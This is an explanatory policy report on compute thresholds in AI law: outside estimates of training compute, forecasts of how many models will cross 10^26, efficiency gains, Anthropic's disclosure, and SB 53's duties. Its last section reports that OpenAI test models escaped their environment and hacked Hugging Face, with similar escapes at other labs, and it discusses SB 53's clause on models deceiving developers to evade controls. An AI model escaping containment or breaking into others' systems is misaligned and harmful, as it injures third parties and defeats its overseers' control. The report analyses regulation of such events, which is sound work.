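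Outsiders rarely know how much compute a particular developer uses for post-training. When Epoch AI broke down OpenAI's 2024 spending, it assumed that post-training for the company's o-series reasoning models took between 1% and 30% of the compute used for the underlying model. For a model with 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training, adding 1% would hardly change the total, while adding 30% would raise it to 1.04 × 10^26, above the American threshold.

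The database and the laws also count compute differently. Epoch AI records fine-tuning in a separate column from the main training total, whereas the state laws add the two, so an entry can be accurate by the database's definition but lower than the legal total. An estimator using the hardware method will get too high a total if they apply pre-training's utilisation to every chip-hour. Reinforcement learning gets fewer operations out of each chip-hour because the model spends much of the time writing out its attempts one token at a time.

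It is also unclear what counts as training compute. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated data for it. If so, outsiders would need to know how the training data was produced, which developers usually keep secret too.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4

Epoch AI's work gives two quite different estimates for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Its list of models above 10^25 operations puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below California's threshold. But when Epoch AI estimated the model's cost, it used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third-party estimate, and concluded that OpenAI had used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 10^15 operations a second per chip and 35% utilisation, the total is between 1.1 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 operations.

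The hardware evidence deserves more weight because the group said it knew more about GPT-4.5's chips and training time than about its total in FLOP. Epoch AI's later article on GPT-5 supports this evidence, putting the cost of pre-training GPT-4.5 at around $200 million. At $2 an hour, that would buy 100 million H100-hours, or about 1.3 × 10^26 operations at the same utilisation. GPT-4.5 therefore probably used more than 10^26 operations, but this is not certain, because the low end of the hardware range gives 9.3 × 10^25 if utilisation is cut to 30%.

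In September 2025, Epoch AI argued, without giving a figure, that OpenAI had likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. That would make GPT-5 the first GPT generation to use less training compute than its predecessor. Part of Epoch's reasoning was that better post-training could match the performance of roughly ten times as much pre-training, and that OpenAI was under pressure to release a model quickly. Scaling up the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments.

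GPT-5 may well have taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but that doesn't show whether it passed 10^26 operations. GPT-5 was below the American threshold if GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations, but it could have been on either side if GPT-4.5 took 3 × 10^26. The comparison also covers only the final training run. According to the article, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once its experiments are included.

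The total compute used to train Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is very uncertain, but the legal answer is still fairly clear. Epoch AI estimated the total at about 5 × 10^26 operations, the largest training run it knew of. In a separate study of the electricity, water and money used to train the model, Epoch started from 246 million H100-hours and estimated a cost of $490 million. At a peak of 10^15 operations a second per H100, those hours give between 2.7 × 10^26 and 4.4 × 10^26 operations for utilisation of 30% to 50%. Reaching 5 × 10^26 would take about 56% utilisation, or some use of a faster number format.

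Epoch AI also estimated the chip-hours, using what it knew about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up, so any error in the Grok 3 figures carries over to Grok 4. It warned that xAI's public statements "are often vague". But if the hours are roughly right, average utilisation would have to be below about 11% for the total to be under 10^26. Even heavy use of reinforcement learning would probably not lower it that far.

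Several modest errors can also combine to make an estimate wrong by several times. In December 2026 Anthropic said that outsiders overestimate its training compute, according to a Chinese technology news story, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, who posts hardware estimates on the forum LessWrong, then revised his guess of 3 × 10^26 operations for the initial training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models, in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. He lowered his figure for active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion, and for training tokens per parameter from 120 to 60.

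Under the standard formula, those changes reduce the total from 3.0 × 10^26 to 7.3 × 10^25. Cutting the parameters lowers the total in two ways, because a smaller model at a given ratio of tokens to parameters also trains on fewer tokens. Nesov had relied partly on what the model's size would imply for Anthropic's profit margins, and he made the new parameter count fit by assuming that the chips ran less efficiently. He still called the result a guess. Prices and margins had been compatible with totals above and below 10^26, and he chose the lower total only after the developer made a statement.

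### The models with no estimate

Eight of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP have no numerical estimate. They are OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and Sora, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2 and Veo 3. The researchers put them above the threshold based on their performance and the two companies' computing capacity. They also named 22 models that they thought were below the threshold but couldn't rule out.

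The gap had grown by late 2026. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found that half of the notable models in the data had no compute estimate, and that most of these were frontier models. No developer had reported a total for any of the leading models on her timeline, and almost all of those from the past year lacked even a rough outside estimate. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, a longer article published the same day by Our World in Data, adds that the existing estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more. Ritchie and Bachler both call on companies to publish the totals they already have.

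These gaps also distort statistics. Epoch AI's counts of models above a given amount of compute include only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate. When a developer stops disclosing the details needed for an estimate, its new models can be missing from the count even if they are the largest ever trained.

Researchers have also begun to estimate developers' total computing capacity, which is easier to observe than a single training run because chip sales and data centres leave more public evidence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and running their models. These estimates can show that a company could have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but not that it did, since the same chips also run experiments and serve customers.

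### Who in government relies on these figures?

There is little direct evidence that officials rely on outside estimates. Epoch AI states that the UK government cites its research, which suggests that officials read it but does not show which figures they used or whether any decision depended on them. The White House official who said in 2023 that no model on the market would exceed 10^26 gave no source.

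Outside estimates are easier to trace among organisations that advise governments. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (September 2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would train a model with at least 10^27 operations before June 2027. The question's background relied on Epoch AI's data and treated Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 as the largest training run to date. RAND does much of its work for the US government but is not part of it, so this shows the estimates being used in policy research rather than in an official decision.

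The European Commission's research centre describes the same two basic ways of calculating a total as the guide by Sevilla and colleagues. Lennart Heim, a co-author of that guide, made the case for thresholds with Leonie Koessler in 2024. The law has also influenced outside estimates. When Epoch AI compiled its list of models above the EU's threshold, it left out fine-tuned versions of models already listed, because discussions of the AI Act at the time suggested that regulators would not treat most of them as separate models.

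## Have the forecasts behind the thresholds held up?

The American officials who chose 10^26 in 2023 expected the next generation of models to exceed it. Models did exceed it, but about nine months later than the trend implied. With training compute doubling every six months, a developer starting from GPT-4's estimated total would have reached 10^26 around May 2024. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its data above that level was xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025. Epoch AI estimates Grok 3's total at 4.6 × 10^26, which is about 22 times GPT-4's and about 50% more than the trend predicted for Grok 3's release date.

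A lawmaker can tell from the size of the largest training run when the first model will cross a threshold, but not how many will follow. That number determines how many companies a law covers and how much work it gives a regulator. The first detailed forecasts of the number appeared in spring 2025, after the EU had set its threshold but before California, New York and Illinois had enacted theirs.

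### Two forecasts of how many models would cross

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the compute available for AI and assumed that 40% of it would go to training. In their projection, training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. They divided it among models of different sizes and counted the models above each threshold. They expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP (90% intervals).

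Kumar and Manning forecast that more models will cross each threshold every year than the year before. The thresholds are fixed while models keep getting larger, so at first only the largest models exceed them, and later mid-sized ones do too. The count is much steadier if the threshold moves with the largest training run. For models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, their median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

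Epoch AI published its own forecast about a month later. The researchers first projected each year's largest training run from the money spent on hardware, the computing power a dollar buys, and the length of the run. Next they projected how many notable models developers would release. A model counts as notable if it sets a record, costs a lot to train, or attracts many users or citations. Finally, they spread those models over a range of sizes below the largest run, following the pattern from 2010 to 2024.

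In the median scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year and the number of notable models grows by 18% a year. That gives about 10 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. At the low extreme, where investment levels off and only one or two developers keep up, there would be about 10 such models by the start of 2027 and 61 by 2030. At the high extreme, where investment booms and is spread across many developers, there would be about 80 by the start of 2027 and 528 by 2030.

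The two forecasts are roughly compatible. Interpolating Epoch AI's median scenario gives about 150 models above 10^26 at the end of 2028, close to the top of Kumar and Manning's range.

Epoch AI also tested its method on past data. Using only data up to 2022, it predicted how many new models would exceed each of four high thresholds in 2024, and was off by five models on average. With data only up to 2019, it was off by 8.5. An error of five is about 2% of a forecast of 235 but half of a forecast of 10, so the forecasts for the early years, when the counts are small, are the hardest to judge.

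At least one government took an interest in this work. Epoch AI thanks an official at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for his "support and input throughout the project", though the acknowledgement doesn't show that the department based any decision on the result.

### How undisclosed models enter the forecasts

Both forecasts draw on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which has estimated compute totals for some undisclosed models and none for others. Kumar and Manning used an estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o as their starting point for 2024. OpenAI never published the real figure, so Epoch AI estimated it at 3.8 × 10^25 from the model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of about two on average. If the estimate was double the real figure, then at 4.1-fold growth a year the forecast has models crossing each threshold about six months too early.

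Models without a compute estimate are missing from the data. Of the 70 notable models from 2023 that Epoch AI could have counted, only 44 had a compute figure. The researchers argued that including the rest would make little difference. It would raise the projected number of new notable models from 61 to 88 in 2025, but only from 140 to 155 in 2030.

That argument covers notable models of every size, but the count above 10^26 depends on the largest ones. Ritchie found in 2026 that most notable models without an estimate were frontier models, so the missing data is concentrated near the threshold, where each missing model affects the count most.

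### The count so far

Epoch AI's own list of models above 10^25 is the natural check on the forecasts, but in November 2026 its newest entries were still from mid-2025. The 33 models on it had accumulated at about 15 a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023. To reach Kumar and Manning's range by the end of 2028, developers would have to release about 20 such models a year from mid-2025 for the low end and about 78 a year for the high end.

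Only Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26 on the list. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, but the researchers thought the true total could be anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The list predates Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, and GPT-4.5 probably also exceeded 10^26, based on the hardware evidence. The public evidence therefore supports perhaps three or four models above 10^26 by July 2025, compared with the ten that Epoch AI forecast for the start of 2026.

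Developers may have closed the gap in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro are on the list without a figure, and no developer has reported a total for the leading models released since. But Anthropic's recent statement that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train suggests a lower count. So far the evidence fits the conservative scenario better than the median one, but too many totals are missing to rule out the median scenario.

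The forecast for the largest run has fared worse. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still put the growth of training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. If the largest run had grown fivefold every year since GPT-4, it would have reached about 6 × 10^27 by September 2026. The largest known run was still Grok 4, at about a twelfth of that. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the first model above 10^27 should have appeared about a year after the first above 10^26, or early in 2026.

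Secrecy could account for some of this shortfall, since a larger run may have taken place that outsiders couldn't estimate. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from late 2025, offers independent evidence of a real pause, and attributes it to a shortage of chips and cheaper ways to improve models. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a run of 10^27 operations would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. He called that "pretty irresponsible", because the company needed them for experiments and for its users. He didn't expect a new pre-training run of that size until 2027.

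The chip shortage has since eased. A training run of 10^27 operations over 100 days would take about 290,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity was equivalent to 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. A run of that size would have needed three quarters of the company's capacity at the end of 2024 and about a sixth a year later. If OpenAI still hasn't attempted one, a shortage of chips no longer fully explains why. The forecasts assumed that developers with more computing power would train larger models, but developers can also use it for experiments, post-training and serving users.

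### Capability that doesn't come from a bigger training run

Reinforcement learning gave developers a way to improve a model without a larger pre-training run. According to Transformer, each earlier GPT generation had taken roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, a trend that would have put GPT-5's pre-training at about 10^27 operations. OpenAI instead concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

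Reinforcement learning can lower or raise the number of models above a threshold. It lets developers put off larger pre-training runs, which lowers the number. But the laws also count post-training compute, so as developers use more of it, models that were below the threshold after pre-training can end up above it.

Epoch AI also left variants out of its forecast. It counted DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. It noted that guidelines for the EU's AI Act treat a modified model as distinct if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. As post-training grows, more variants will qualify as distinct models, and the number of models counted under the Act could exceed the forecast.

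Developers can also get more out of a model by using more computation each time it answers. The model can reason for longer, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU threshold, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging approach all fail to cover this computation. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in one that works longer on each answer. This hundredfold reduction is illustrative rather than measured, and the extra computation needed each time someone uses the model offsets part of it. Epoch AI said in its forecast that the effect of this kind of computation on training was an open question.

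Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, can save a great deal of training compute too. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities but took only 3% of the compute. If a developer achieved the same ratio with a larger model trained using 10^26 operations, the smaller model would take 3 × 10^24, below both the European and American thresholds. DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards, so the ratio may not hold for frontier models.

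The total is also small only because researchers usually leave out the teacher's compute. Someone still has to train the teacher, and distillation alone doesn't make a student more capable than its teacher. Distillation therefore does little to help the most capable model at any given time escape a threshold, but it can spread that model's capabilities to others that no threshold covers.

### How quickly a fixed number ages

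Algorithmic efficiency affects every model, including those trained without a teacher. Developers keep finding better methods and better data, so the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. If efficiency triples annually, a capability that would have taken 10^26 operations in 2023 takes a third as much in 2024, a ninth in 2025 and a twenty-seventh in 2026:

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

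That is less than 4% of the American threshold and well under half of the EU's. A developer in 2026 could therefore stay below both thresholds while building a model as capable as one that would have reached both in 2023. No known model took 10^26 operations to train in 2023, so the starting point is hypothetical. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and by the same calculation, matching its capabilities in 2026 would take about 8 × 10^23.

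A common estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay revised in February 2026, lists three similar estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed halves every eight months, a fall of about 2.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold, and a study of open models estimated threefold. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also uses threefold.

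The rate is less certain than their agreement suggests. Ho was the lead author of a 2024 study that estimated it at threefold, but with updated data the 95% interval for that estimate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. His best guess, counting post-training, is now tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, and he says it might change from day to day. The table repeats the calculation at each of these rates.

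**Compute needed in 2026 for what 10^26 operations would have achieved in 2023**

| Efficiency gain per year | Basis | Compute needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Low end of the 2024 study's interval | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's interval | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | Central estimate of the 2024 study | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 50-fold | High end of Ho's interval | 8.0 × 10^20 |
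| 64-fold | High end of the 2024 study's interval | 3.8 × 10^20 |

At every rate in the table, the compute needed for the same capability falls below the American threshold within three years. It also falls below the EU's if efficiency improves by more than about 2.15-fold a year, as it does in the central estimates but not at the low ends. The fastest rates are hard to believe if sustained for three years. After three years at 50-fold a year, matching a 2023 model trained with 10^26 operations would take about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for ImageGPT in 2020.

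Other studies have found faster rates than threefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put many tests on one scale and found rates higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports a weighted average of 60-fold and a median of 16-fold. Its forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. The paper measures how quickly developers catch up with a capability that someone else has already reached, which is the relevant rate for judging how soon a model with that capability could be trained using less compute than a fixed threshold.

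Other evidence suggests slower progress. Some improvements help large models much more than small ones. In one experiment that Ho describes, the transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. The same study implies that efficiency rises about 2.2-fold a year at 10^23 operations. At that rate, the 2023 capability would take about 9 × 10^24 operations in 2026, just under the EU's threshold. The study tested only small models and left out gains from post-training.

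Secrecy is one reason the intervals are so wide. To measure efficiency, researchers need each model's training compute, its release date and some measure of its capabilities, and Ho notes that they often don't know the compute. They also have trouble separating the effect of better methods from that of better data or training aimed at the tests. A legislator who wanted to adjust a threshold for efficiency would therefore need a rate that researchers can't estimate precisely, partly because developers withhold the same figures needed to check whether a model meets the threshold.

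### Too low and too high at once

A fixed threshold becomes too low as training runs grow, because it covers more models that are no longer exceptional. It also becomes too high as training gets more efficient, because increasingly capable models stay under it.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations has both included weaker models and missed a stronger one. Epoch AI's list of models above the threshold includes Inflection-2, from 2023, and the first Mistral Large, from early 2024. By August 2025, newer models were far more capable than either. DeepSeek-V3 was still near the state of the art at that time, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary. DeepSeek had trained it with about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold.

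OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and Ho estimates that GPT-5 used around a fifth as much training compute. A fifth of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations is 10^26, which is the American threshold, so GPT-5 may be exempt while Grok 4 is clearly covered. Yet GPT-5 scores higher on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, at 150.0 compared with 147.4 for Grok 4, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

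A single threshold also suits some kinds of model poorly. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate ESM3, a model for designing proteins, as posing systemic risk. Its developer trained it with about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. That is above the separate threshold of 10^23 that President Biden's order set for biological models.

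Changing the threshold reduces one error and increases the other. Lowering it to 10^24 would cover DeepSeek-V3, but 50 to 100 models had passed that level by mid-2025, according to the commentary on the draft treaty. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that had reached 10^23. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would spare regulators from examining ordinary models for some years, but as of September 2026 it would have covered no model with a public estimate. Leaving it at 10^26 doesn't avoid the problem either, because Epoch AI expects the average notable model to use that much compute by 2030, though only the largest runs reached it in 2025.

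## Which powerful models fall below 10^26?

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic, a leading American developer, disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. California's SB 53 doesn't count models trained with less than that as frontier models. Earlier evidence that powerful models can stay below the American threshold came mostly from outside estimates, or from companies such as DeepSeek that train with unusually little compute.

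Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the disclosure in a post on X. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, calls him the company's chief architect. He wrote that people tend to overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models need, and that many of them took well under 10^26.

### What Anthropic left out

McCandlish named no models and gave no totals. "Most" could mean anything over half, and it counts small models the same as large ones. Anthropic releases models in several sizes, so it wouldn't be surprising if most were below 10^26. McCandlish's more surprising claim is that these include "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", a phrase the forum writer Vladimir Nesov quotes in his reply to backslashN. The plural implies at least two such models, but McCandlish didn't explain how he judged that they had pushed the frontier.

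He also didn't explain how Anthropic counts compute. 机器之心 describes the figure as the compute for a single training run, which could mean pre-training alone. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified on X that it includes post-training and reinforcement learning. That would bring it close to the total defined in California's law, which adds those stages together. It's still unclear how Anthropic treats less obvious items, such as the compute used to train a larger "teacher" model.

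The post indirectly suggests that some of the models below 10^26 are above 10^25. Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10^25, and McCandlish expects that change to bring more Claude models under regulation, according to IT之家. Developers must notify the European Commission of models above 10^25, so its officials may already know which Claude models fall between the two thresholds.

McCandlish said developers usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. A rival that knows a model's capabilities and training compute can work out how efficient the developer's methods are. He accepted that the disclosure would put Anthropic at some disadvantage, but thought the issue had become important enough to justify it. He thinks training compute tracks the capability frontier less closely than people expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. He wants regulators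 to look at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run.

McCandlish said that Anthropic can't see its rivals' training figures either, but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Public evidence doesn't show whether this is true. If it is, equally capable models from OpenAI or Google took more compute and are more likely to be above 10^26. The threshold would then put more duties on the less efficient developer for a model that is no more dangerous. If it isn't, many of the rivals' leading models may be below 10^26 too.

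### How the disclosure compares with outside estimates

Outsiders had placed several Claude models near the threshold or above it. The table sets their estimates beside Anthropic's own statements.

**Estimates and statements about Claude models**

| Models | Source | Training compute (FLOP) | Position relative to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Epoch AI, using Anthropic's comments | 3.4 × 10^25, range 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 | Below, as Anthropic confirmed |
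| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Epoch AI | 1.5 × 10^26, range 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Uncertain |
| Later Opus 4 models | Nesov, before the disclosure | 3 × 10^26 | Above |
| Later Opus 4 models | Nesov, after the disclosure | About 7 × 10^25 | Below |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Anthropic | No totals | Below |
| Mythos and Fable models | Nesov, after the disclosure | 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0, as a working assumption | Above, he guesses |

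Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 may still be right, because that model came out in 2025 and McCandlish was talking about models released in 2026. But if Nesov's new figure is correct, his earlier guess was about four times too high.

That error came from two assumptions, each of which doubled the estimate. Nesov had assumed that Anthropic used the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips and trained with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. He now guesses about 25,000 chips and 16-bit numbers. California's law counts every operation equally, however many bits the numbers have, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can double its legal total with the same chips in the same time.

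Nesov also guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below 10^26 and Opus 5.0 possibly is, while Opus 5.5, Mythos and Fable are probably above it. 机器之心 calls Fable 5.2 Anthropic's strongest released model. If Nesov is right, the threshold covers that model but not several others that were recently close to the best. He based these guesses partly on the wording of the post.

Anthropic spends enough on compute to afford training runs above 10^26 operations. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million, so that quarter's spending would have covered about 70 such runs. But Anthropic also had to run experiments and serve customers, so a company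 can spend this much in total while each model it releases stays below the threshold.

In September, Anthropic also began to report how it divides its compute, one of the three measures in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Such figures describe a whole company, but the American laws apply to individual models.

The replies to backslashN were mostly about international agreements. Several proposed treaties would have inspectors monitor large computing clusters, on the theory that building a dangerous model requires one. backslashN thought the disclosure was very bad news for such plans, and another commenter inferred that secret projects would be easier than the planners had assumed. Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods developed since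 then are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 operations to match it, which is exactly California's threshold. Any further gain in efficiency would put an equally capable new model below the threshold.

### The closest disclosure from a rival

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published some figures on its models' training, but not compute totals. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pre-training loss, or prediction error, of the company's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus an unreleased model from November. 机器之心 reports that Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a common limit for this loss and hold back until they are better at monitoring and understanding their models.

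Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December with the same kind of curve for Claude. It runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability.

Neither curve shows which companies are above 10^26. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, a point Faisal (2026) attributes to Kaplan in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Even within one company, a fall in loss could come from more compute or from better methods, and a reader can't separate the two without knowing the compute. The curves also stop at the end of pre-training, so they leave out reinforcement learning, which counts toward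 the legal total. Kaplan objected that reinforcement learning now drives the gains in capability.

McCandlish's post is less detailed than the loss curves and gives no number for any model. But it is more useful for applying the law because it places a group of models on one side of a legal threshold, which OpenAI's curve doesn't do.

### One model above the threshold and others below

SB 53 can still apply to a company with most of its models below 10^26, because a single frontier model makes the company a frontier developer, even if that model is unreleased or still in training. If training Mythos or Fable took more than 10^26 operations, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its revenue puts it in the "large" tier.

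That status doesn't extend the law to the company's other models, because SB 53 attaches nearly all of its safety duties to frontier models.

**Duties under SB 53 for a large developer with models on both sides of 10^26**

| Duty | Model above 10^26 | Model below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report at release | Required | Not required |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Required | Encouraged but not required |
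| Include the model in the published safety framework | Required | Optional |
| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state summaries | Required | Optional |

Suppose a developer has an older model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and a newer, more capable one that took 8 × 10^25. The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the older model but not when it releases the newer one. If the newer model escapes the developer's control and injures someone, the developer does not have to report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the developer then uses another 3 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the improved version counts as a frontier model.

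Models below 10^26 fall outside the New York and Illinois definitions too.

California's legislators expected the threshold to miss some dangerous models eventually. In a finding reproduced in *California SB 53* (2025), they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. They seem to have assumed that frontier models would exceed 10^26. McCandlish's disclosure undermines that assumption, since some of the models below the threshold came from a leading company and advanced the frontier when it released them.

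The split between models also makes alleged violations harder to judge. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 by releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, but that framework only has to cover frontier models. The allegation therefore depends on Astra being above 10^26. It may well be, but OpenAI has not published a training compute total that would confirm it.

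### Why OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), none of these incidents triggered California's law. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

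The attack could have fallen outside the law for any of three reasons. The models may have been below the 10^26 compute threshold, the attack may not have met the law's definition of a reportable incident, or the law may not have applied because OpenAI was still testing the models. More than one of these may be true.

SB 53 requires incident reports only for frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. If both of OpenAI's models were at or below that threshold, the company didn't have to report the attack, however serious it was. IT之家 paraphrases McCandlish as saying that the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because the rules relied on the 10^26 threshold alone. But he also said that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data, so he must have been relying on someone else's account of OpenAI's models. OpenAI hasn't published the models' training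 compute, so the public can't check whether they fall below the threshold.

**The definition of an incident.** Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident under SB 53:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
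- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

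The attack on Hugging Face was a break-in at another company. There is no report that it injured anyone or caused catastrophic damage, so it doesn't meet any of the definitions that require physical injury or catastrophic harm. The same attack by a model trained with ten times the threshold compute wouldn't meet them either.

The clause on deception is the closest match, because the models did get past OpenAI's controls. But the state would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI, that the test wasn't meant to elicit this behaviour, and that the episode revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue each point either way.

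OpenAI had not released the two models. That matters for transparency reports, which a developer owes only when it deploys a model, and SB 53 doesn't count giving others access mainly for development or evaluation as deployment. It matters less for incident reports, because the statute's reporting system must record whether an incident involved internal use of a frontier model, so legislators clearly expected reports about models the public couldn't use. Unreleased models could still fall outside the incident-reporting duty if they were partway through training and hadn't yet passed 10^26, because the definition of a frontier model covers one that "was trained" with more than that amount.

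The incident definition is the best-supported explanation. Anyone can compare the attack with the wording of the law, and unless the deception clause applied, the models' training compute doesn't change the result. The compute threshold may also have been a reason, or even enough on its own, but showing that would require figures from OpenAI.

California's explanation is compatible with this reading. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack didn't meet SB 53's "reporting threshold". The phrase more naturally describes how serious an incident has to be than how much compute a model took, but it could cover both, since all four definitions of an incident are limited to frontier models or to risks from them.

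State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted the original bill. SB 1047 had a broader definition of an incident, which included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one had yet been hurt. But it had the same compute threshold and added a cost threshold, so it would have helped only if OpenAI's models exceeded both. If the models were below 10^26, SB 1047 would not have covered them either, which makes Wiener's criticism hard to reconcile with McCandlish's explanation.

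In August, OpenAI asked for a narrower change to SB 53. The law would cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and developers would have to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI's definition of such an incident, quoted by Constantin, includes conduct that could "bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, which closely matches the Hugging Face attack. But as Constantin describes it, the amendment still applies to frontier models, so without a lower compute threshold it would not have covered OpenAI's own incident if the two models were below 10^26.

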